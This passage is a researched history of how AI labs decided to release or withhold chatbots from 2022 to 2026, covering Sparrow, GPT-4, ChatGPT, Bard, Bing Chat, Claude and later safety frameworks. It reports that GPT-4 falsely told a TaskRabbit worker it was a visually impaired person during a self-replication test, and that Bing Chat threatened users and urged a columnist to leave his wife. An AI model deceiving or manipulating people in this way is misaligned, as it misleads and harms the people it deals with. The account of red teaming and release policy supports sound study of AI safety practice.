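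Amodei called Anthropic's position in 2022 a "one-time overhang", meaning that it briefly had a powerful model that the public knew nothing about. Once several companies sell similar chatbots, a lab that withholds its own does much less to delay the technology's arrival. The founders' willingness to withhold a model again will therefore matter only if Anthropic again has something that nobody else is selling.

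### How DeepMind trained Sparrow

DeepMind announced Sparrow on 22 September 2022 and published much more about its faults than Anthropic did about Claude's. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) described Sparrow as "a research model and proof of concept". DeepMind built it to answer questions, search the internet for evidence, and follow written rules about what not to say.

Sparrow had 23 rules. Some were as broad as "Do not make statements which are threatening", while others covered a single kind of behaviour, such as offering financial advice or pretending to be human. DeepMind's researchers consulted earlier studies of harmful language and an in-house lawyer when they wrote the rules.

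DeepMind's researchers trained Sparrow by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They began with Chinchilla, the company's language model with 70 billion weights, and gave it a sample of good conversation to imitate. Paid participants then chose the best of several possible replies. In a separate task, they saw a single rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and judged whether they had succeeded. The researchers used these judgements to train one set of models to predict which reply people would prefer and another model to predict whether a reply broke a given rule. They then adjusted Sparrow's weights so that its replies scored better on both predictions.

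The best version of Sparrow drafted eight replies to each message, four of them after a Google search. The scoring models picked one, and if that reply relied on a search result, the user saw the relevant excerpt next to it.

Writing separate rules had practical advantages over asking people whether a conversation was harmful in general. Participants looking for any kind of harm seemed less likely to try to get financial advice than those assigned the rule against it, even though the general instructions also listed it. A classifier that learned the rules separately ranked a rule-breaking conversation above a compliant one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for one that learned a single safe-or-unsafe label.

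### What the tests of Sparrow found

Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. The chatbot DeepMind had started with broke the rules about three times as often. That is a large improvement, but a member of the public can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent 8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

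1 − 0.92ⁿ

which is 57% after ten attempts. The average also hides weak spots. Training did not fix the problem for the rules on stereotypes, insults, subtle slights against social groups, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues thought that Sparrow often found web pages that supported a bad answer. They had also collected less training data on these rules to protect participants from upsetting material, so their care for the testers may have made the chatbot less safe.

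When participants looked for harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a problem that none of DeepMind's rules covered, so a chatbot could follow every rule and still do harm.

The best-known figure for Sparrow's accuracy is 78%, the share of its answers with evidence that participants judged both plausible and supported by that evidence. DeepMind's announcement gave this as the rate for factual questions in general, which overstates it slightly. Sparrow showed evidence for only 84% of the replies that needed it, so the share of those replies that were both plausible and supported was closer to

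0.84 × 0.78 ≈ 66%

The lack of evidence was sometimes harmless. For example, Sparrow sometimes declined a medical question, as its rules required, and participants often changed their minds about whether a reply needed a source. But a supported answer can also be wrong if its source is wrong. Some of the researchers checked claims from 100 ordinary conversations themselves and judged around 80% true or mostly true. They added that false answers were not hard to find if one looked for them.

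Training also worsened a kind of bias that shows only across many replies. A rule can stop a chatbot from saying that women make bad scientists, but not from rarely mentioning women when people ask about notable scientists, because no single reply breaks the rule. On a test whose questions did not contain enough information to answer, the trained Sparrow was considerably more likely than the original model to choose the stereotyped answer.

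Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told VentureBeat that the lab had not deployed Sparrow because it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". DeepMind's published results support his account, so its case for withholding Sparrow is better documented than Google's for withholding Meena. But like Google, DeepMind set no standard for release. Glaese and colleagues wrote that the rules needed "substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage", without saying how many rules would be enough or how often Sparrow could break them.

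### The private test that DeepMind planned

DeepMind's plans changed within four months. In an interview for Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* in January 2023, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, warned against moving too fast and said that Sparrow might go into a private beta, a test with a limited group of users, later that year. The Independent presented Sparrow as a possible rival to ChatGPT. The plan was still in place on 2 March, according to Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023).

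DeepMind does not appear to have published any new safety results for Sparrow between September and January, and the obvious change in that time was ChatGPT's success. That suggests competitive pressure influenced the plan for a private test. But the test was a modest and reversible step that could have revealed faults paid participants had missed, so the plan did not contradict Irving's view that Sparrow was unfit for general use.

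There is no public sign that the test took place. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group (*Timeline of Google Gemini*). The combined lab turned to a new family of models, Gemini, which Google launched that December (Fortune, 2023). The merger probably explains why Sparrow disappeared, though DeepMind has not confirmed this. If so, Google dropped Sparrow for a newer project that mattered more, and Sparrow never passed or failed a safety review for release.

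### GPT-4 between August 2022 and March 2023

GPT-4 is the least clear case of withholding, because OpenAI kept changing the model until its release in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks and safeguards, states that GPT-4 "finished training in August of 2022". This most likely refers to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-4 to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, partly with data from earlier models such as ChatGPT.

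That August OpenAI also began recruiting outsiders for red teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. More than 50 experts took part, from fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. One of them connected GPT-4 to tools for searching research papers and chemical suppliers. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the combined system found similar compounds for sale. The drug was a harmless example, but OpenAI acknowledged that someone could use the same steps to look for alternatives to dangerous chemicals.

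The Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money and other resources without help. In one exercise, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the website TaskRabbit for help with a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it was a person with poor eyesight. The group concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at copying themselves. But the group never had the final version, which OpenAI said was better in some ways relevant to the tests.

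The months of work improved GPT-4 by OpenAI's measures. The released version scored 19 percentage points higher than OpenAI's previous model at avoiding false statements about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding invented details when working from a text it was given. OpenAI reported that the released version was much less likely than an early one to help with attacks or illegal purchases. The company described its safeguards as "limited" and "brittle in some cases", and did not name a score that GPT-4 had needed to reach.

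It's hard to say how much of this time was a delay. OpenAI spoke of six months of safety research, risk assessment and further development before the launch, while others have put the wait at about eight. *GPT-4′s release was delayed by ~8 months*, a forum post, suggests that OpenAI might have needed most of that time to make the model useful, with the safety tests running alongside. This was openly a guess, but it is plausible because fine-tuning makes a model both more useful and safer. If OpenAI would have needed until early 2023 to finish a good product anyway, its caution did little to delay the release. The outside testing was still valuable, since OpenAI could act on what the experts found before releasing the model.

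### OpenAI's forecasts about a race

OpenAI said it also waited to release GPT-4 because it was worried about "acceleration risk", the risk that a launch could speed up AI development and push labs into a race that lowered safety standards. Anthropic had the same worry about Claude, but OpenAI tried to measure the effect. It recruited forecasters with good records in prediction contests and asked them how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of GPT-4's launch would affect the pace of competition.

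The forecasters predicted that delaying GPT-4 another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI wrote that recent launches had shown that keeping quiet has limited effect, particularly when a model offers something new that is easy to use. It did not explain why it rejected the further delay. One possible reason is that a race was already under way by March 2023, so six more months would have hurt OpenAI more and achieved less than before. OpenAI also called its forecasting methods experimental, and giving up six months of sales because of them would have been a lot to ask of any company.

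The launch of ChatGPT was a larger inconsistency. OpenAI spent the autumn of 2022 testing GPT-4, partly out of concern about a race, and during that work it launched a weaker chatbot that set one off. If the Reuters account is right, it did so because it feared a competitor would be first. In its charter, which the system card quotes, OpenAI warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), and to help it instead. Nobody was that close in 2022, so the promise did not apply to Anthropic's chatbot.

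## How ChatGPT changed other labs' release decisions, November 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website where anyone could ask about almost anything. Within four months, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic had all opened chatbots to outside users. The change was sharpest at Google, which had refused wide access to Meena and LaMDA for almost three years.

### Why OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November

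ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a December 2021 system that searched the internet and wrote answers, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). During 2022, an OpenAI team connected a similar conversational interface to GPT-3.5, an updated version of GPT-3.

OpenAI nearly dropped the ChatGPT project. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reports that early testers weren't sure what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data to train them. In an interview quoted by Willison (2025), Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that nobody at the company had been "that enamored" of the general chatbot.

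In mid-November OpenAI executives told staff to release ChatGPT within two weeks. Three people with knowledge of the company's plans told Roose (2023), in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, that OpenAI had intended to launch GPT-4 in early 2023 along with a few chatbots, but some executives feared that rivals would release their own chatbots first. The executives also thought feedback on an older model would help them improve GPT-4. Roose's column named no rival, but it appeared nine weeks after the launch, so it strengthens later reporting that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot caused the rush.

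Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, who worked on ChatGPT, emphasized a different motive when they spoke on the record to The Verge. They said OpenAI's co-founder John Schulman had the deciding vote. He and the chief executive, Sam Altman, believed it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly. Some colleagues had just watched Galactica fail and wanted to wait for GPT-4 or a more polished product. Both motives may be genuine, but fear of rivals better explains the two-week deadline, because a wish to learn from users would have justified a launch in February just as well.

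OpenAI was also raising money at the time. The company told Kahn that this was a coincidence.

In an internal poll, most OpenAI staff guessed that ChatGPT would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users. The highest guess in a separate betting pool on the first week was 100,000, according to an article in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023). Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023) reported that Brockman expected no more than one Twitter thread with 5,000 likes. OpenAI was worried that GPT-4 might set off a race, but it had little reason to fear that releasing ChatGPT would do so, because it expected the product to interest only a few tens of thousands of people.

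ChatGPT had more than 1 million users within five days. After two months, according to two people who spoke to Roose, it had about 5 million visits a day and over 30 million users, more than 300 times the highest bet. The better-known figure of 100 million users came from the analytics firm Similarweb, which estimates traffic partly from browser extensions. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considered the lower figure much more reliable.

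### What OpenAI tested before the launch

The GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT had finished its first stage of training in early 2022. OpenAI then trained it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, as DeepMind had done with Sparrow. Trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both user and assistant, and ranked alternative replies from the model. A separate filter warned users about some kinds of unsafe content or blocked it.

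OpenAI (2022) listed false answers first among ChatGPT's limitations and explained why they were hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check replies against, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. The trainers also wrote the sample conversations from their own knowledge, although the ideal answer depends on what the model knows. For example, if a trainer gives the correct date of an obscure battle that the model never learned about, the model learns to state dates confidently whether it knows them or not.

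Schulman told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that the team's biggest concern was the model's tendency to make things up. But InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, was already available, as were other companies' models, so the threshold for releasing ChatGPT was being better than those models on factuality and safety. If it was, "it should be good to go". ChatGPT did a bit better in the company's "limited evaluations", so OpenAI released it.

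This threshold was clearer than most of the period, since a test could show whether the model had met it. Its weakness was that it compared ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, which had different users. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that ChatGPT produced some unwanted replies in testing, but that GPT-3.5 produced all of the same kinds. GPT-3.5 had reached the public mainly through developers, who could add their own filters and knew the model was unreliable. ChatGPT was open to anyone with an internet connection, including schoolchildren and patients, so a failure rate that was acceptable for developers could do much more harm.

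Accounts of the safety testing are hard to reconcile. Jan Leike, who led the team working on making models do what users want, said that everybody at OpenAI tried to break the model, and that outside groups did the same. The Verge reports that the system had not been tested for security vulnerabilities when the two-week sprint began, so the team concentrated on red teaming. But The Atlantic reports that the launch was so quiet that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened. These employees may have tested the model without knowing its release date, in which case they had no chance to argue about whether the results were good enough.

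OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview", and Altman warned in December that "it's a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now". Like Meta's Galactica, ChatGPT invented facts in fluent prose, but Meta had promised relevant references and scientific knowledge, while OpenAI had told people to expect plausible nonsense. OpenAI's staff had also prepared for contempt or indifference. Reporters and researchers criticised ChatGPT for errors and bias, and many schools banned it over cheating, but people kept using it.

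### Google's change of course in December

About four weeks before ChatGPT's launch, the Google research executive Zoubin Ghahramani told the Associated Press that Google would not let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls", at least "not at this stage" (O'Brien, 2023, *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). He added that it would not be responsible for Google to be the company driving that. His objection was partly to Google going first, and that part no longer applied once OpenAI released ChatGPT.

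Google's leaders still defended caution at the December staff meeting, although Jeff Dean, its AI head, conceded that ChatGPT "really strikes a need that people seem to have", according to 9to5Google (2022). Newsio (2022) reported that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff that Google had "a lot" planned for 2023 and needed to be "bold and responsible".

By then Pichai had probably already changed direction. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that he decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately, and that Google's whole agenda changed in nine days. On a Friday afternoon that December, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told four employees to rewrite a product safety presentation for the Advanced Technology Review Council. Walker now had to persuade the council, a group of powerful executives, to drop its usual caution.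 If the nine days began with ChatGPT's launch, that Friday was 9 December, four days before the press reported on the staff meeting.

Jen Gennai, who ran the group that upheld Google's AI Principles, attended the council's meeting and described it to her staff. In a recording of her account, she says Walker told the executives that AI products were the company's priority and asked, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." He told them to fast-track AI projects, though some executives said they would maintain safety standards. Communications Today reported these details in April 2023 in *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, which draws on internal documents and 15 current and former employees of the two companies.

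Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* recounts that Google's management declared a "code red" that month and asked the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which relied on 18 current and former workers, reports that employees said the company's leaders had also settled on a way to take more risk: they would call new products experiments, which they thought might lead the public to forgive the products' faults.

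### Bard's announcement and release

Fortune (2023) reported that Google announced Bard, an "experimental conversational A.I. service" based on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023. Microsoft unveiled its own chatbot the next day. In Google's promotional demonstration, Bard wrote that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers pointed out that another telescope had taken one in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February.

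Inside Google, people working on Bard learned to move at "Bard speed". Victor reports in *Google's 'Wartime' Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that a legal review could start and end in a day. In February 2023 an employee posted a note reading "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed it, and many agreed that the chatbot got simple facts wrong. Shortly before the public release, Google asked employees to test Bard. One found that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another thought its advice on scuba diving could cause serious injury or death.

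Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March. The reports in Bloomberg and Communications Today describe in unusual detail the checks it went through.

| Check | What it required or found | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety score | Products had to reach 100% | Kept the requirement |
| Fairness score, for bias | Gennai suggested 80% or 85% might be enough, and that 99% might not be necessary | Gave no public account of Bard's score |
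| Employees' tests | Wrong and sometimes dangerous answers | Released Bard with disclaimers |
| Risk evaluation by two reviewers | Bard was not ready and Google should block the release | Released it as an experiment |

Google therefore had numerical thresholds by this time, though it had disclosed none when it withheld Meena and LaMDA. They are hard to interpret, because Bloomberg does not explain how Google calculated the percentages or what a fairness score of 85% would mean for a user. Gennai also offered her figures only as a suggestion at a meeting, saying "80, 85 percent, or something". Her reason for suggesting them is clear, because she told her staff in December that some compromises might be necessary to speed up releases.

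The launch of Bard is the best-documented case of Google overruling its own safety staff. Two members of Gennai's team recommended blocking the chatbot. According to two people familiar with the process, she removed that recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Gennai disputes this. She told Communications Today's original reporters that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks. She said in a statement to Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, because she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch.

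Gennai also said that reviewers were not supposed to judge whether Bard should proceed, because it was an experiment. That label lowered the public's expectations, but it did not make Bard's diving advice safer. If Gennai described the rule correctly, it also meant that the release decision belonged to executives whom Walker had just told to move faster, not to the people who assessed the risks.

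Her team had already documented other concerns about chatbots, including harm to users who become emotionally attached to them.

### Google's own explanation

Google told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Fox Business, that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products. It said it wanted to give Bard to testers, even if it wasn't perfect, because there was now a lot of public excitement. The company added that LaMDA had improved over the years on measures such as safety and accuracy, but it did not compare Bard in March with the LaMDA it had withheld the previous autumn.

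Elizabeth Reid, a vice president of search at Google, denied that the company had rushed. She testified for Google in an antitrust trial later in 2023, saying that Microsoft's presentation had also contained errors and that the technology was new and made mistakes. "That's why we've been hesitant to put it forward," Verdict (2023) quotes her as saying. Her comparison with Microsoft shows that Google did no worse than its rival, but both companies could have rushed.

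Google's release of Bard was more defensible than Reid's testimony suggests. Google kept Bard separate from its search engine, limited the number of early users and warned them about mistakes. Reid's staff had been giving internal demonstrations of search tools with generated answers since early 2022, so Google's plans predated ChatGPT, although they became urgent after its release. Some employees thought that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. But these arguments would also have supported a limited release of LaMDA a year earlier, when Google decided against one.

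### Bing Chat

Microsoft unveiled Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine, on 7 February 2023. It ran on an early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had adapted for search, as the company confirmed in March. OpenAI had spent months testing GPT-4 by February, but a model can behave differently after another company customises it.

Microsoft had been planning its chatbot before ChatGPT existed. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, tried OpenAI's newest model in the summer of 2022, decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team to use it. Ethics specialists and other employees had objected in the spring of that year, writing that the technology behind the chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Some argued that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a system that made up details. Three people involved told Communications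 Today that the specialists could not find out what data OpenAI had used.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, replied that experts from across the company had worked on Bing and that key people did have access to the data. Microsoft linked the chatbot to search results to make it more accurate, filtered out hate speech and obviously harmful content, and limited the initial release. It described these precautions but did not publish a score that Bing Chat had to reach.

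Within days, users reported disturbing conversations. The chatbot insulted some people and threatened others. In the best-known case, it called itself Sydney, told a newspaper columnist that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The columnist had talked to it for about two hours, and the length mattered because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. Once an exchange has become emotional or hostile, the model's next replies are likely to be too.

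On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day, limits it later relaxed in steps. Starting a new conversation cleared the earlier text, so the chatbot was less likely to drift into the behaviour that had made headlines. The fix was crude. It prevented long, useful conversations and did nothing about false answers, which can appear in the first reply, but it addressed the publicized problem while keeping the product online.

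Microsoft took Tay down after 16 hours in 2016 but kept Bing Chat running. Two differences help explain why. Tay posted its abuse publicly on Twitter, whereas Bing Chat replied to one user at a time, although people shared screenshots. Microsoft could also reduce the problems with Bing Chat by changing one setting. Removing Tay's "repeat after me" command would similarly have prevented many of its worst posts, but Microsoft shut Tay down instead.

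The bigger change was in what closing the chatbot would have cost. Tay was a research project that earned nothing. Bing had about 3% of the search market, compared with more than 90% for Google, whose search business took in $120 billion in the first nine months of 2022, according to Kahn. That is about $160 billion a year, so each percentage point of the market was worth roughly

$160 billion ÷ 90 ≈ $1.8 billion a year

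to Google. Microsoft would probably have earned less per search, but even a few points would have been valuable. Nadella told a reporter on launch day, "I want people to know that we made them dance", meaning Google (Neuron Makers' *Code Red*).

Microsoft's decision to keep Bing Chat online was easier to defend than its decision to launch the chatbot without a limit on session length. The conversations were unpleasant, but adding a warning and shortening sessions were reasonable responses. Microsoft's failure to find the fault before launch is harder to excuse, because testers could have found it by talking to the chatbot for an hour or two, much as a hostile tester could have found Tay's flaw. Microsoft had seven years of experience by then, but its users again discovered the problem.

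Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, expressed the company's attitude in an internal email that March. According to Communications Today, he called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry then about problems that Microsoft could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product would win in the long term, and that the gap between first and second was sometimes a matter of weeks. That month Microsoft also laid off the remaining members of its Ethics and Society team, which had documented concerns about Bing after the launch. Crampton said hundreds of employees were still working on ethics.

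### Claude's release

Anthropic opened Claude to outside customers on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Businesses had to apply, and most used the model through an API, so the launch affected far fewer people than ChatGPT's. Anthropic opened a Claude website to the general public in July. The company had said it would deploy Claude once the gap with public systems had narrowed. ChatGPT and Bing Chat had already narrowed it, and GPT-4 narrowed it further on the day Claude was released. Anthropic was therefore following the condition it had described, unlike Google, which was changing conditions it had applied to earlier models.

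### An illustration of the cost of waiting

A simple calculation shows how a company can reverse its decision about a chatbot that hasn't improved. The numbers are invented. Suppose that launching a flawed chatbot costs a company 20 in expected embarrassment. Suppose also that if the company waits and a rival succeeds, it loses a market worth 100. If p is the chance that a rival succeeds, the company saves money by launching when

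p × 100 > 20

| Chance that a rival succeeds | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of launching | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 20 | Wait |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | Neither |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | Launch |

When p rises from 10% to 80%, launching becomes better for the company than waiting, even though the chatbot's safety hasn't changed. This calculation includes harm to users only if it embarrasses the company, so harm to someone who follows bad medical advice and never tells anyone is left out.

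The calculation assumes that a company that waits loses the whole market. Schillace evidently believed something close to that, but Pichai wrote to Google's staff in February that some of the company's most successful products had not been first and had earned users' trust over time. If Google would have lost only 15 by being a few months late, it should have waited even if a rival was certain to succeed. Google released Bard the following month, so its leaders either feared a larger loss than Pichai's email implied or thought that an "experiment" would cause them little embarrassment.

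### Which explanation fits the evidence

There are four common explanations for the wave of releases, and each changes the calculation. Competitive pressure raises p. Proof of demand makes the market look more valuable. A safer model and evidence that users tolerate mistakes both reduce the embarrassment a lab risks, but only a safer model would also have reduced the harm to users.

Training with human feedback made ChatGPT's launch possible, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI launched it in November 2022. The company credited human feedback with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful replies, and ChatGPT refused many requests that an untuned model would have answered. But OpenAI had already released InstructGPT, trained by nearly the same method, in January 2022, and Agarwal said the team didn't consider ChatGPT a completely new risk.

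A breakthrough in safety would explain even less about Google's decision. If Google's chatbot had become safe enough to meet the old standard, the company would have had no need to discuss a lower one, and its reviewers would have had less reason to recommend blocking the release. Microsoft's chatbot threatened users within days of its launch, which is also hard to reconcile with such a breakthrough.

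ChatGPT made mistakes constantly, but millions of people kept using it. Google's leaders seem to have concluded that users would forgive a chatbot's errors if it was suitably labelled. Yet this tolerance may have been specific to ChatGPT and its first users. Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, told The Verge that early adopters were comfortable with its limitations and knew to check its answers, but that most people were not engineers and should not have to. Agarwal observed that a single factual error became a big issue for Google and Microsoft because people expect search engines to be accurate. Google learned this in February, when its value fell by $100 billion after one wrong sentence about a telescope. It still released Bard six weeks later, so users' tolerance can't have been its main reason for doing so.

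Proof of demand and competitive pressure are difficult to separate, because a rival's chatbot is only a threat if people want it. Meta, one of Google's largest competitors, opened BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022, and Google didn't declare a code red in response. Google acted only when a rival's chatbot became popular, and Dean's remark that ChatGPT met a need suggests that Google's leaders had underestimated how many people wanted to talk to a chatbot.

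OpenAI also underestimated demand for ChatGPT, which weakens any claim that the company knowingly started a race. Its evidence of demand before the launch came from about 50 friends and relatives of the team, about a tenth of whom used ChatGPT every day. The company later saw this as a sign that people would keep using it, but at the time the response looked lukewarm.

The best explanation for Google's decisions is that it felt pressure to compete after ChatGPT's success made the demand for chatbots clear. Its agenda changed in nine days, its top lawyer ordered executives to fast-track projects, and it announced Bard the day before Microsoft's event. No new safety result accompanied any of these steps. The same explanation fits OpenAI's two-week deadline, except that OpenAI was reacting to a rival product that had not yet appeared.

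Microsoft is a partial exception. Nadella had made his decision before ChatGPT's launch, so the chatbot's success may have affected the speed and ambition of Microsoft's plans but did not prompt them. Microsoft wanted to take search users from Google, which it had been losing to for well over a decade. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, said that the push to retain dominance was producing "a race to the bottom" (AI Now Institute). Her description fits Google, which had a dominant position to protect, but Microsoft and OpenAI had little share of the search or chatbot market and released their products because they hoped to gain more.

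## Written release rules and whether they held, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published rules for releasing its models on 19 September 2023, six months after it first offered Claude to customers. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each company promised to test new models for certain dangerous abilities and to add safeguards before releasing a model with those abilities. Google had reversed its position on public chatbots within weeks in 2022, and its AI Principles were too general for anyone to show that it had broken them. With the new written rules, outsiders could at least see when a lab changed them.

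### What the first frameworks required

Anthropic (2023) limited its Responsible Scaling Policy to catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the US system for handling dangerous biological materials. Claude 2, Anthropic's newest model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested its ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

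Anthropic promised not to release a level 3 model until leading experts had tried hard to get its help in causing a catastrophe and failed. It expected this testing to take at least dozens of hours for each dangerous subject. Before training such a model, it also had to have security in place to protect the weights from theft. If its safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay release.

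The company also tried to avoid passing a threshold by accident. It measured progress in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. Each test was meant to give a warning when a model was still a sixfold increase away from the real danger point, and Anthropic would repeat the tests after every fourfold increase. A model that narrowly avoided the warning could therefore grow by a factor of 4 before the next test, which left a margin of

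6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

or room for another 50% increase. The calculation depends on someone being able to measure the sixfold gap. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one subject had not been designed to do so, and it dropped the requirement because nobody could yet make such predictions confidently. Anthropic (2026) records this in its log of updates, along with a round of tests that it finished three days late. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six. These were small lapses, but outsiders would probably never have heard of them without a written rule.

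OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) dates the company's first Preparedness Framework to December 2023. OpenAI rated each model's risk in areas such as hacking and biological weapons as low, medium, high or critical, and would release only models whose risk was medium or lower after safeguards were added. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework listed "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection.

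These rules were more specific than anything labs had published about chatbots before 2023. Google reported LaMDA's safety score but didn't say what score it needed for release, while Anthropic described the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards and what it would do if it didn't have those safeguards. The frameworks were also much narrower. They dealt with a danger that the earlier chatbots didn't pose, and left the harms that had worried Google mostly to ordinary product decisions. Anthropic gave a 2018 language model as an example of level 1 and thought that Claude 2's competitors probably belonged at level 2. Meena, LaMDA and Galactica would all have fallen well below level 3, so such a policy would have let their makers release them with their biases and false statements largely intact.

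### What a lab may do if a rival goes first

In 2022 Anthropic held Claude back until the gap with public systems narrowed, so the timing of its release depended on its competitors. Anthropic rejected that kind of reasoning in its 2023 policy, writing in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would loosen its rules only after consulting governments.

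Thirteen months later, Anthropic made a much broader exception, as the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* pointed out. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection and created a serious risk for the world. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Google DeepMind had written in February 2025 that its adoption of its own rules might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

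| Lab | What would trigger the clause | Conditions the lab set for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and remain more protective |
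| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers fail to adopt similar rules | None as specific as OpenAI's |

Anthropic's reason was that its own contribution to the danger would be small if a rival had already created it. Whether that is true depends on who would use the second model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's unprotected model creates a 2% chance of catastrophe each year. If the same attackers would use either model, adding another one leaves the chance at about 2%. If the second model gives different attackers an equal and independent chance of success, the total becomes

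1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%

which is almost double. A lab would need evidence about attackers, as well as about its rival's safeguards, to know which case applied.

OpenAI set stricter conditions than Anthropic, particularly the promise to announce any change, but each company would judge for itself whether the conditions were met. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The critics had a precedent to worry about, because as early as 2019 labs were looking at each other's releases to decide how much of a model they could prudently publish.

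The same revision, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), also reduced the ratings to two thresholds. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability needs them during development too. An internal safety group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can reject. Fortune reported that OpenAI also no longer required tests of whether a model could spread disinformation, although misleading news was the first misuse OpenAI named when it withheld GPT-2. The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

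### Anthropic's change to its promise to pause

Anthropic had to apply its level 3 safeguards for the first time in May 2025. It later credited its policy with forcing it to develop classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. This was a success for a written rule, but Anthropic also narrowed the rule that May. The safeguards no longer had to stop theft by employees who had access to the systems that process the model weights, or who could request temporary access. Anthropic explained that large-scale misuse was more likely to come from someone getting around the safeguards than from theft. The argument is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it before it had to meet the standard.

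Anthropic replaced its whole policy on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It dropped its general promise to pause whenever its models outgrew its safeguards, and instead made promises about "highly capable" models, which at first meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

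| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Match or exceed those safeguards, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
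| A close race with a careless competitor | No promise to delay |

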